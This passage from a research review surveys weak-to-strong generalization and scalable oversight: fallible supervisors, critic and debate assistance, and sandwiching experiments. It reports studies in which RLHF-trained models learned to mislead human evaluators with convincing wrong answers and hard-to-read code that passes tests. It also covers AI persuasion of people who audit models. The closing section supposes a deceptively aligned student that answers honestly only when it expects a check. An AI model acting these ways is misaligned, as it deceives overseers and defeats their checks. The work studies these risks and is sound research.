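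Fact-checking provides the best evidence that people can improve on a more accurate model. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI fact-checker that correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This gain may be slightly inflated because the team chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences.

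Later attempts to choose between people and models were less successful. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the model alone, too little for their study to distinguish from chance. On their deception tasks, the model's confidence predicted whether it was right no better than guessing. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even the best selection rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

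A student that learns from human labels faces a similar problem, because it has to work out which disagreements the person is right about. If its confidence doesn't indicate this, a student that overrules the person only when confident will still discard some correct labels, because it will sometimes be confidently wrong.

Help from a model can also make people's abilities more nested. In one condition, Shi and colleagues showed people up to three answers suggested by Sonnet, in random order and with short explanations. Accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. Overall accuracy barely changed, but people could correct far fewer of the model's errors. The effect depends on the type of help. In the fact-checking study, people who saw only search results and quotations became more accurate where the AI was right and no less accurate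 where it was wrong.

None of these studies involved a superhuman model, and people's advantages may shrink as models improve. Jain and colleagues argue that people will keep one advantage, because they are by definition the better judges of what people want. Experiments with nested supervisors may therefore be least representative of human oversight in reward modeling.

### Supervisors with a specialty

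Human experts are often reliable in one area and unreliable just outside it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* gives the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. The paper imitates this with small image classifiers that are trained on one kind of data and then label another, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations or tissue images from a different hospital.

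In a test with 19 kinds of image distortion, students did worse than their supervisor on 11. On three datasets with more natural changes, the average PGR was 0.02 with plain finetuning and 0.03 with the confidence loss. On ordinary photographs without these changes, they were about 0.61 and 0.68. A supervisor's average accuracy on familiar material therefore poorly predicts how well a student will learn from that supervisor on other material.

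The paper's own method, RAVEN, uses several supervisors. It first trains the student on items the supervisors all agree on, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor as training continues. With three supervisors, this raised the average PGR on the image datasets to 0.16. In most cases, RAVEN gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it had no correct answers to check the supervisors against.

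RAVEN gives each supervisor one weight for the whole dataset. A developer with a panel of specialists would want to trust the cardiologist on hearts and the neurologist on brains, which requires weights that vary by item. The team tried such weights, but they worked less well, which the team attributes to the difficulty of optimizing them. Most of the supervisors differed only in their random starting points, and the team doubts that such supervisors capture the diversity of human annotators. When the team instead trained supervisors on data from separate camera locations, hospitals or time periods, RAVEN's average PGR was only about 0.10.

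These supervisors capture how experts fail outside their field, but probably not what experts know that a strong model doesn't. The supervisors trained on separate data averaged 47.4% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the strong ceiling. With a gap that large, overruling the supervisor is usually right. The results for the confidence loss are mixed and don't show how much it would hurt accuracy with a real specialist as the supervisor. It did worse than plain finetuning on satellite images and product reviews, but on the reviews it also did worse when the supervisors labeled familiar data.

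A closer test would use a supervisor that is better than the student in one subject. The student could be a large model whose pretraining data had no medicine, like the one Rathi and Radford built, and the supervisor could be a small model trained heavily on medicine. On a mix of medical and other questions, the student should defer to the supervisor about medicine and overrule it about most other subjects. A few thousand labels probably wouldn't teach the student medicine, so the experimenters should also show it the supervisor's answer to each test question. They could then compare the student's score with the share of questions that at least one of the two models can answer alone. A method that makes students more confident in their own answers could do well on the other subjects and still get most of the medical questions wrong.

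## Fixed labels and open-ended outputs

A doctor who supervises a medical model can often choose correctly between two diagnoses. If the model writes a forty-page treatment plan, the doctor may overlook a dangerous drug interaction, sense a problem without knowing how to fix it, or accept a bad plan because its justification is persuasive. In most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor only chooses a label, so the only mistake it can make is choosing the wrong one.

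### What the standard tasks assume

Burns and colleagues converted each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer. They kept as many right answers as wrong ones. If either kind still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped items at random until the two were equal. Guessing therefore scores 50% on all 22 language datasets.

The reward-modeling task also offered two options, and people had compared the responses before the student's training began. Chess puzzles allowed many moves, but only one counted as correct. In all three kinds of task, each item had one right answer, and nothing the student did affected which items the supervisor labeled.

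When a task has two possible labels, a student that identifies a wrong label can get the right answer by switching to the other, but a student that rejects the supervisor's chess move still has to find a better one. This may be one reason PGR on chess was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, while students of very weak supervisors recovered more than 20% of the gap on the language tasks. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

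The confidence loss relied on the balance between yes and no. It trains the student partly on its own answers, rounded to yes or no, and Burns and colleagues set the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes. If the student gives four items a 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% probability of yes, a 50% cutoff would round all four to yes. The balanced cutoff falls between 80% and 70%, so the loss pushes the student toward no on the last two. Balancing made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but it improved results significantly in a few cases.

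Classes are rarely this balanced in real oversight. If 2 of 100 programs contain a security flaw, a cutoff that labels half of them as flawed mislabels at least 48. Burns and colleagues advise calculating the cutoff from the weak labels when classes are unequal. But if the supervisor flags only one of the two flawed programs, the cutoff will label only one program as flawed, and the student's training targets will miss at least one flaw.

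A student that writes programs has no such cutoff, because its outputs do not fall into two classes. The team considered the balancing practical only for tasks with few classes. They also tried a variant that multiplies the two models' probabilities without comparing items within a batch, and thought it might extend to generated text. In preliminary tests, it beat plain finetuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss.

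Yes-or-no tasks are still a reasonable model of one plan for superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues hoped to use weak labels to train a superhuman reward model or safety classifier, which would judge another model's work by giving short answers. They did not test the next step, in which developers train another model to produce work that the judge rates highly.

### Training against a fallible judge

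A supervisor's error rate on a fixed set of items depends on the choice of items. When a model instead writes the outputs and training rewards approval, the outputs shift toward whatever the supervisor approves, including bad work it should have rejected.

Suppose a supervisor approves every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones. If half the programs in a test set are correct, its verdicts are 97.5% accurate. Suppose a model then makes 100 attempts at a problem it can't solve. If the supervisor has an independent 5% chance of approving each attempt, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Training rewards only the incorrect programs that the supervisor approves, so the model produces more of them, and the supervisor's accuracy on this problem could eventually fall close to zero.

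On problems the model can often solve, correct programs earn the reward much more often than convincing wrong ones, so training with the same supervisor mostly teaches the model to write correct programs. The harm therefore depends on how often a convincing wrong answer is easier to produce than a right one. A superhuman model could solve more problems, which would help, but it could probably also write more convincing wrong answers.

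A high PGR does not show that a reward model can withstand this pressure. A reward model that recovers 80% of the gap still makes some mistakes, and training against it favors outputs that exploit them. Burns and colleagues left testing this to future work. Developers can limit the damage by collecting new labels from the supervisor on the outputs that training produces, but this corrects only the mistakes that the supervisor does not share.

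### Evaluators who became easier to fool

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects human evaluators. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

For the questions, the team trained with two different reward models. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other learned from chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, the team rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

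The team then hired 35 people to judge answers within three minutes and 10 students to judge programs within ten minutes. The evaluators could run the programs, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs that the models wrote before and after training, for 250 questions per dataset.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
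| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The share of wrong outputs they approved on the questions also rose from below half to well above half. Students tend to copy mistakes that supervisors make on most similar items, so labels from the same kind of people could go from useful to harmful because the model being judged had changed.

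The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but 27% of the dataset's own, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

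Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe, but it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, with an AUROC of 0.993. Success at detecting planted flaws may therefore be weak evidence that a probe can detect flaws that arise from training against a fallible judge.

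### How much of the result survives

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect may come from mistakes in the training setup. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the short and full versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the short ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. Usually, neither the model being trained nor the reward model had enough information to identify the right answer, so training could reward little besides how correct an answer sounded.

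The original team replied that limited information was part of a realistic simulation of human evaluation, though their paper had not mentioned it. People often judge work without reading everything relevant, but developers would normally let the model itself read the passage it has to answer questions about.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In the original setup, it had stayed at about 50%.

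They conclude that missing information was entirely responsible for the original pattern, but one of their tests suggests otherwise. When they withheld the information again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell during training. The change of model or the added reasoning must therefore have mattered too. They also define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy. A model that kept guessing while its arguments became more convincing would not meet this definition, although it could still mislead people in the way Wen and colleagues reported.

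The critique did not repeat the human evaluations, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The programming result is more credible than the result for questions, but the size of both effects is uncertain. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

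Neither version tested the situation weak supervision is meant to represent. In the original experiment, both the model and its judge lacked the information they needed, and in the repaired one both had it. A person overseeing a superhuman model is more like a judge who has not read the passage evaluating a model that has. Experimenters could train a model under these conditions, where either a right answer or a convincing wrong one could win approval, and measure which becomes more common.

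### Persuasion

The models in these experiments were small, and evaluators judged their outputs without interacting with the models. More capable models can also respond to a supervisor's doubts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy issues. They measured how far people's agreement with a policy moved on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had chatted about something neutral.

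Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points. AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and delayed its replies by about a minute and a half, to match the debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the average number of accurate claims explained 75%.

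People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. An assertive tone didn't explain the AI's advantage either, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders. Training raters to ignore confident wording, which misled the crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues, might therefore not protect them from a model that persuades by making many claims.

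Hackenburg and colleagues list the judgments of people who audit AI systems among the things a misaligned system could influence. Their results do not show how often this would succeed, because they instructed the AI to persuade and used opinion questions with no correct answer. A reviewer who expects errors and has time to check claims might also resist better than a survey participant. The effects faded, and the AI's fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. That fading would not help a supervisor who records a verdict right after the conversation.

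A small classifier cannot be persuaded in this way, because it has no opinion to change over a conversation, but training can still find text that it wrongly scores highly. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a model trained against a simple automatic score wrote barely readable summaries, which a person would reject immediately. Using a small model as the judge may therefore make exploitation look more common than it would be with people, but also easier to notice. The usual experiments fix labels in advance, so they leave out both kinds of exploitation and are too optimistic in this respect.

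### Learning from a weak supervisor's own writing

A supervisor can also write example answers instead of judging the student's. This avoids rewarding the student for being persuasive, but the student trains on complete texts that contain the supervisor's mistakes along with the qualities developers want.

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small model, Falcon-7B, instructed to answer questions like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, it answered in a convincing pirate voice but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The team finetuned GPT-3.5 on answers like this one, which taught it the style but made it less useful. Asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the finetuned model replied like a pirate but didn't give any, although the original GPT-3.5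 could easily do so.

Their theory treats the strong model as a mixture of several ways of answering, one of which is the way developers want. Finetuning draws the model toward the weak answers while a second force, of strength η, keeps it near its original behavior. If the supervisor's errors are systematic, the student's expected error is at least

(1 / (1 + η))² × supervisor's bias² + (η / (1 + η))² × original model's bias² + a term that is never negative

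The original model's bias is its distance from the desired behavior, such as its failure to talk like a pirate. With η = 0, all of the supervisor's squared bias remains. With η = 1, a quarter of each squared bias remains, plus the last term. Neither changing η nor adding more weak answers removes both biases. The supervisor's random errors do average out, as they do with yes-or-no labels.

This is consistent with the proof by Charikar and colleagues that a student can improve on its supervisor by the amount they disagree, because a student can beat its supervisor and still have errors that further weak training won't remove.

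Somerstep and colleagues propose refining the weak answers before training on them. Developers put several of the supervisor's questions and answers into a prompt, add a new question, and have the original strong model answer it. The examples show the kind of answer developers want, and the strong model supplies the content from its own knowledge. Developers then finetune the strong model on the new answers. In the pirate example, GPT-3.5 kept the voice and correctly named Paul Newman. The team also used the method to teach GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini mathematical reasoning and a style of explanation.

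Refinement is also limited because it relies on prompting, which Burns and colleagues suspected benefits more than finetuning does from tasks the model has already seen in pretraining. It may work for writing like a pirate, which many people have done, but examples of human research plans may only lead a superhuman model to write another human-level plan.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* identifies a more general problem, which is that the strong model has to infer the intended way of answering from flawed examples and will sometimes infer the wrong one. If it is right 90% of the time with a given number of examples in the prompt, the other 10% of the refined answers will follow a different way of answering, however many questions developers refine. The paper proves that under its assumptions neither direct training nor refinement converges on the desired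 behavior, even with unlimited data.

It also describes an idealized procedure that does converge, using deconvolution, a statistical technique for separating a mixture into its hidden components. This procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, but it is meant to show that better methods could exist. In a test on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 failed to learn when trained directly on the weak models' solutions. Refinement worked better, but not as well as training on solutions from a capable model.

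The case for refinement also depends on Somerstep and colleagues' assumption that the weak supervisor's answers partly match the intended way of answering and have nothing in common with the other ways the strong model might answer. This is plausible when the supervisor is a small model that confuses two actors. But a strong model that can simulate people may already be able to answer as a particular expert would, and that expert's examples, mistakes included, would fit this way of answering better than they fit the truth. The refined answers could then repeat the expert's mistakes. Experimenters could test for this by writing examples that all reflect one common misconception, then checking whether the strong model corrects it when answering new questions.

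## One-pass labelers and overseers who investigate

The small model in a weak-to-strong experiment labels each item once, without help, before the student's training starts. A doctor who reviews a model's treatment plan can look up a drug, ask the model to justify a dose, have another model criticize the plan, or decline to judge it. If the trained model later prescribes too many antibiotics, the doctor can change the labeling instructions and start again.

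These abilities should make people's labels more accurate than those of an equally knowledgeable labeler who works alone, so in this respect the experiments are too pessimistic. But help also changes which mistakes remain, and some of those may be easier for a student to learn.

### Questioning an unreliable model

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way to study such help before models surpass experts. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than specialists. The specialists only grade the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give sound medical advice without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature.

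In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model but not train it, and published answer keys replaced the specialists. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other had five minutes to answer each question on a story of about 5,000 words from the QuALITY dataset.

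| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model did alone. The study was small, with four people per task and 100 questions in each condition. The team excluded one participant from each group who had done far better than the others without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which overseers of a superhuman model could not.

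According to their notes, the participants asked the model for definitions and single facts before asking about the question itself. They restarted the conversation to see whether the model would give the same answer, and asked about each answer option separately. For the stories, they asked for quotations and searched for them in the text. Restarting exposes errors that vary between attempts, and searching for quotations exposes invented evidence. Neither exposes a false claim that the model makes every time about something the person can't check.

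Working with the model also made people more confident. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and the typical gap between their confidence and accuracy grew from 6 to 12 points. On the stories, the gap fell from 17 to 7 points. A student trained on the assisted exam answers would get more accurate labels but less reliable information about which ones to doubt.

### Declining to judge

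Suppose a supervisor answers 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly but only 55% of the 200 it finds hardest. If it skips those 200, 690 of its 800 remaining labels are right, and label accuracy rises to 86%. The student may improve much less than label accuracy does, because the skipped labels were still right more often than wrong. The most harmful labels are on items that the supervisor usually gets wrong, and a supervisor with a misconception often fails to identify those as items to skip.

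In Bowman and colleagues' study, for example, keeping only the questions on which the assisted participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence would have discarded 16 of the 100 exam questions but raised accuracy only from 78% to 81%. Doing the same for the stories would have discarded 11 questions and raised accuracy from 86% to 88%.

People may also rarely use the option to decline. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewing code could decline tasks but declined only 4% of them, typically because the task was broken or not in English.

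Developers can instead choose which weak labels to use after the supervisor has provided them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) does this, and one version of its method raised a student's accuracy on science questions from 88.1% to 90.7%, with a strong ceiling of 93.4%. The method also smooths the weak labels, so this result doesn't show how much selection alone contributes.

### Looking things up and running code

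Looking up a fact corrects mistakes caused by not knowing it, but not mistakes that the sources share or that the person never thinks to check. Running a program corrects mistakes about what it does on the inputs tested. Both methods can make labels more accurate and the remaining errors more predictable.

Suppose that of 100 flawed programs, 60 fail on simple inputs and 40 fail only on rare ones. A supervisor who reads the code misses 40% of each kind, or 40 programs in all. A supervisor who runs a few simple tests and trusts the results catches all 60 that fail on simple inputs but misses 36 of the other 40, for four fewer mistakes overall. But an ideal student that can tell the two kinds apart would learn to reject both from the reader's labels, while the tester's labels would teach it to approve programs that fail only on rare inputs.

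Tools also take time to use. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study could run code and consult reference manuals, and they reported a median of five years' Python experience. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but language models still caught more of the bugs that other contractors had inserted. The team attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

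### Asking for criticism

The same study tested whether a model's criticism helps reviewers. OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to point out problems in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs, described the bugs, and ranked critiques of the altered programs, and these rankings were used to train the critic. For errors that models had made naturally, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

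Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, though more than people working alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so the bugs they missed were probably mostly ones CriticGPT had missed.

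CriticGPT also found mistakes in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem in an answer, a contractor who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

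More accurate labels should help a student, but McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on the assisted reviews. They caution that critics may remove some human biases but introduce others, which could make RLHF worse if they are consistent.

### Changing the rules after seeing the student

In the full sandwiching design, the non-specialists keep revising their approach until they are convinced the model performs well. This helps with the predictable mistakes that harm students most. For example, an overseer who notices that the student approves every answer with a citation can require labelers to open the citations, which corrects a whole group of labels.

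However, the overseer has to recognize the mistake. Doctors who wrongly believe a drug is safe might even "correct" a student that had discovered it damages the liver. Repeated rounds could therefore remove the mistakes people can recognize while making the student more like a human simulator on those they can't.

People may also change the rules because they learn what they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies users who ask a model for software but can't fully specify what they need or reliably check the result. It measures success by how close their oversight comes to an expert's. A small classifier with a fixed labeling task doesn't have this difficulty, but it also can't learn from the student's attempts.

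### Two answers to one problem

Scalable oversight methods help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Ansh Radhakrishnan, Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger argued on the Alignment Forum that scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training are two answers to the same problem. Scalable oversight strengthens the supervisor, ideally until it is more capable than the model it supervises, while weak-to-strong training accepts weak labels and tries to improve the student trained on them.

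The post recommends treating the two as one research direction and comparing them on the same sandwiching tests. Researchers would withhold the correct answers in some domain, allow any combination of techniques, and compare the resulting models. If a small model stands in for the person, it may train on some correct labels from the task, but no other model may.

The post suggests testing in a domain that resembles the domain of interest and may be just as difficult, but where people can already judge the work. For example, designing secure cryptographic protocols could stand in for AI safety research. Researchers could then test the same models they plan to use, instead of extrapolating from weaker ones.

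The post also describes ways to combine the approaches. A rater could ask a model to critique two responses before choosing one and stating a confidence. Developers would then train a reward model only on the confident choices, or on all of them with a confidence loss. A person could also divide a task among several copies of a model, and a stronger model would learn to imitate the whole team from labels with added noise. The noise is meant to stop the stronger model from simulating the team, but when Burns and colleagues added noise to a small model's labels, it did not improve the final performance of the models trained on them.

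Researchers had a practical reason to study the approaches separately. An assisted supervisor must be able to follow instructions and use an argument. A supervisor at the level of GPT-2 falls far short of this, as Radhakrishnan points out, so the OpenAI experiments with the largest capability gaps could not have tested assistance. At the time, models that could use assistance were too close in capability to the strongest models to leave a large gap.

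### Assisted small-model supervisors

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor two kinds of help with science questions. In one test, the student's seven-billion-parameter base model wrote background information about each question. The supervisor's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9%, and the student's from 82.6% to 84.8%.

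In the other test, two copies of the same base model argued for and against each answer. The supervisor's accuracy fell to 64.2% after one round. After three rounds it was 66.7%, still below its unassisted accuracy, and the student scored 82.2%. In one case, the supervisor correctly rejected the claim that organic chemistry is the study of hydrogen, then accepted it after reading the arguments. The team suspected that the arguments were too long and complicated for such a small model, and that the debaters had trouble following their instructions.

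A fair comparison of the two approaches needs to calculate PGR from a shared baseline, because comparing each student with its own supervisor leaves out the gain from strengthening the supervisor. Suppose the strong ceiling is 90%. If each student is compared with its own supervisor, background information lowers PGR from 0.67 to 0.66, even though the student improved. If both are compared with the unassisted supervisor, PGR rises from 0.67 to 0.77.

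*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) used the unassisted supervisor as the baseline. In the version with debate, two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model debated each answer. Four 7-billion-parameter supervisors learned from correct labels and debate transcripts, each from a different set of debates. The student then trained on the average of their labels. The team ruled out GPT-2 models as supervisors because those models lack the ability to work with stronger ones.

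| Dataset | Unassisted supervisor | Student, plain finetuning | Student, debate | Strong ceiling | PGR, plain → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 0.44 → 0.76 |
| BoolQ | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 0.51 → 0.69 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 0.30 → 0.57 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 0.35 → 0.70 |

The improvements in PGR look large because the gaps are small. Debate raised the student's accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.1 points. On AnthropicHH, a dataset of preferences between two responses, the ceiling model did only about as well as guessing, so the PGR there means little.

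Much of the gain also came from combining supervisors. On SciQ, a single supervisor with debate transcripts gave a PGR of 0.50. Four supervisors with the same debates gave 0.53, and four with different debates gave 0.76. Mistakes that depend on how a particular debate went seem to cancel out, much as different people's misconceptions do. The comparison did not include four supervisors trained without debates, so it is uncertain how much debate itself helped.

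These supervisors were also trained on debates with correct labels, so they could learn how far to trust the debaters on that kind of question. People overseeing a superhuman model could learn this only on questions they can already answer.

Strong models can give help that is easier to use than a long debate. *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li et al., 2025) had the strong model write a short decision tree for each item. The weak model then selected the most informative parts and used them to make its judgment. Developers can also train models on the arguments. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) finetuned two vision-language models on reasoning from debates, which raised their average accuracy by 6.8 and 4.3 points.

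### When the assistant's mistakes become the supervisor's

Debate can help a lot when the judge lacks information that the debaters can quote. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debate raised people's accuracy on questions about stories they had not read from 60% to 88%. But an overseer of a superhuman model may have all the relevant information and still not understand it.

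Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested judges that had no information hidden from them. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The team scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer's defense, and in the other two it made no significant difference.

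In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge did less checking of its own when a critic was present. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

The critic's limits also carried over to the judge in the successful pairs, where judges scored within three points of the critic's own score. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that in one of these pairs, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference is probably because harder questions can mislead both the critic and the judge.

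If the model being trained also assists the supervisor, the supervisor may adopt its mistakes. Suppose the model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong before training. An unassisted person who is 70% accurate, and whose errors are unrelated to the model's, would correct 14 of those 20. With the model's help, the person might answer 77 of the other 80 questions correctly but only 8 of these 20. The person's overall accuracy would rise to 85%, but their labels would correct fewer of the model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people Sonnet's suggested answers.

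In both weak-to-strong studies of debate, the assistant and the student started from the same base model. The student may be able to reproduce the assistant's mistakes easily, as it can when the supervisor comes from its own model family. Assistance could then leave fewer errors in the labels but make the remaining ones easier to imitate.

Even so, an assistant can sometimes correct mistakes in its own answers, because checking a solution can be easier than finding one. The models that Elasky and colleagues tested solved 60% to 74% of problems alone but were 76% to 91% accurate at judging solutions. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because guessing works much better on a yes-or-no judgment than on solving a problem. But the team also found that critics helped judges mostly by getting them to reject wrong solutions, which is the kind of correction a student needs.

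### What a closer stand-in would need

The practical obstacle that Radhakrishnan described has become smaller. In one of the pairs that benefited from a critic, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of the logic problems alone, while the stronger model solved 62.5%. Experimenters can now use a supervisor that is far weaker than the student on a task but can still follow an argument. They should first check, as Elasky and colleagues recommend, that the critic judges answers better than the supervisor does and that the supervisor verifies the critic's claims.

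The supervisor would have tools for searching, running code and questioning the strong model. Its use of them would be limited, because otherwise a small model could investigate every item far more thoroughly than people could. Within that budget, it could label many items quickly or a few carefully, a choice similar to the one Mallen and Belrose studied between cheap and correct labels. Experimenters should try several budgets, since the best training method may depend on how much checking the supervisor can do.

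The supervisor should also be able to decline items, and the student's test should include the kinds of items the supervisor declined. Otherwise, a method could score well because the supervisor avoided everything difficult.

After each round of training, the supervisor would see the student's answers to new questions, but not the correct answers. It could then rewrite its labeling rules, relabel old items and decide when to stop. Experimenters would use the correct answers only after the last round.

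They should also vary the number of exchanges between assistants within a round. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit and that later rebuttals changed few verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained a model on a judge's verdicts, found that more turns helped when the judge could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under fifty words. With a stronger judge, preliminary tests found no benefit from adding a reply to the opponent's critique. Experiments without training may therefore underestimate the value of extra turns for a weak supervisor.

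To separate the effect of label accuracy from the effect of error patterns, experimenters could train copies of one student on labels from an unassisted supervisor, one assisted by the student's base model, and one assisted by another developer's model. For each assisted set, they could make a second version with the same number of errors placed at random. If a student learned much better from the version with random errors, the assistant's help would have made the labels more accurate but left mistakes that the student could learn.

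## Students without awareness of oversight or motives of their own

Better tools and more time can improve a supervisor's labels, but they don't change how the student responds to supervision. In the 2023 experiments, the students could do little except fit the labels. They were base models, trained only to predict text, so they had no evident reason to answer differently when they expected a check. A person overseeing a superhuman model may not be able to assume that it will answer the same way whether or not it expects a check.

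### What the assumption allows

Burns and colleagues assumed, in an appendix on how weak-to-strong training fits into a larger plan, that base models would be highly intelligent but not highly agentic, lacking, for example, long-term goals. They assumed such models would therefore not be deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its trainers want because this serves some other goal, and it may stop when it no longer expects to be caught. The plan was to draw out the abilities of a capable but safe base model and use them to build an aligned superhuman model, which might itself be agentic. The team did not consider this or its other listed assumptions "necessarily valid" by default, and wanted researchers to test them, work toward making them true, or limit the damage if they fail.

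If a student is aware of oversight and has motives of its own, a good score on items that people can check is weaker evidence of how it does on the items they can't. Suppose people can check 80 of a student's 100 answers, and the student knows 90% of the answers in each group. A student that ignores oversight gets 72 of the 80 right and 18 of the other 20. One that answers honestly only where it expects a check also gets 72 of the 80 right, but perhaps only 6 of the other 20. The overseers measure 90% accuracy in both cases.

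An indifferent student would treat a wrong label only as a training example, but a strategic student could also treat it as evidence of what the supervisor fails to notice. The labels would then affect what that student shows its supervisor as well as what it learns. A strategic student might also know that a label is wrong and choose when to go along with it, whereas a human simulator copies its supervisor's mistakes without any motive.

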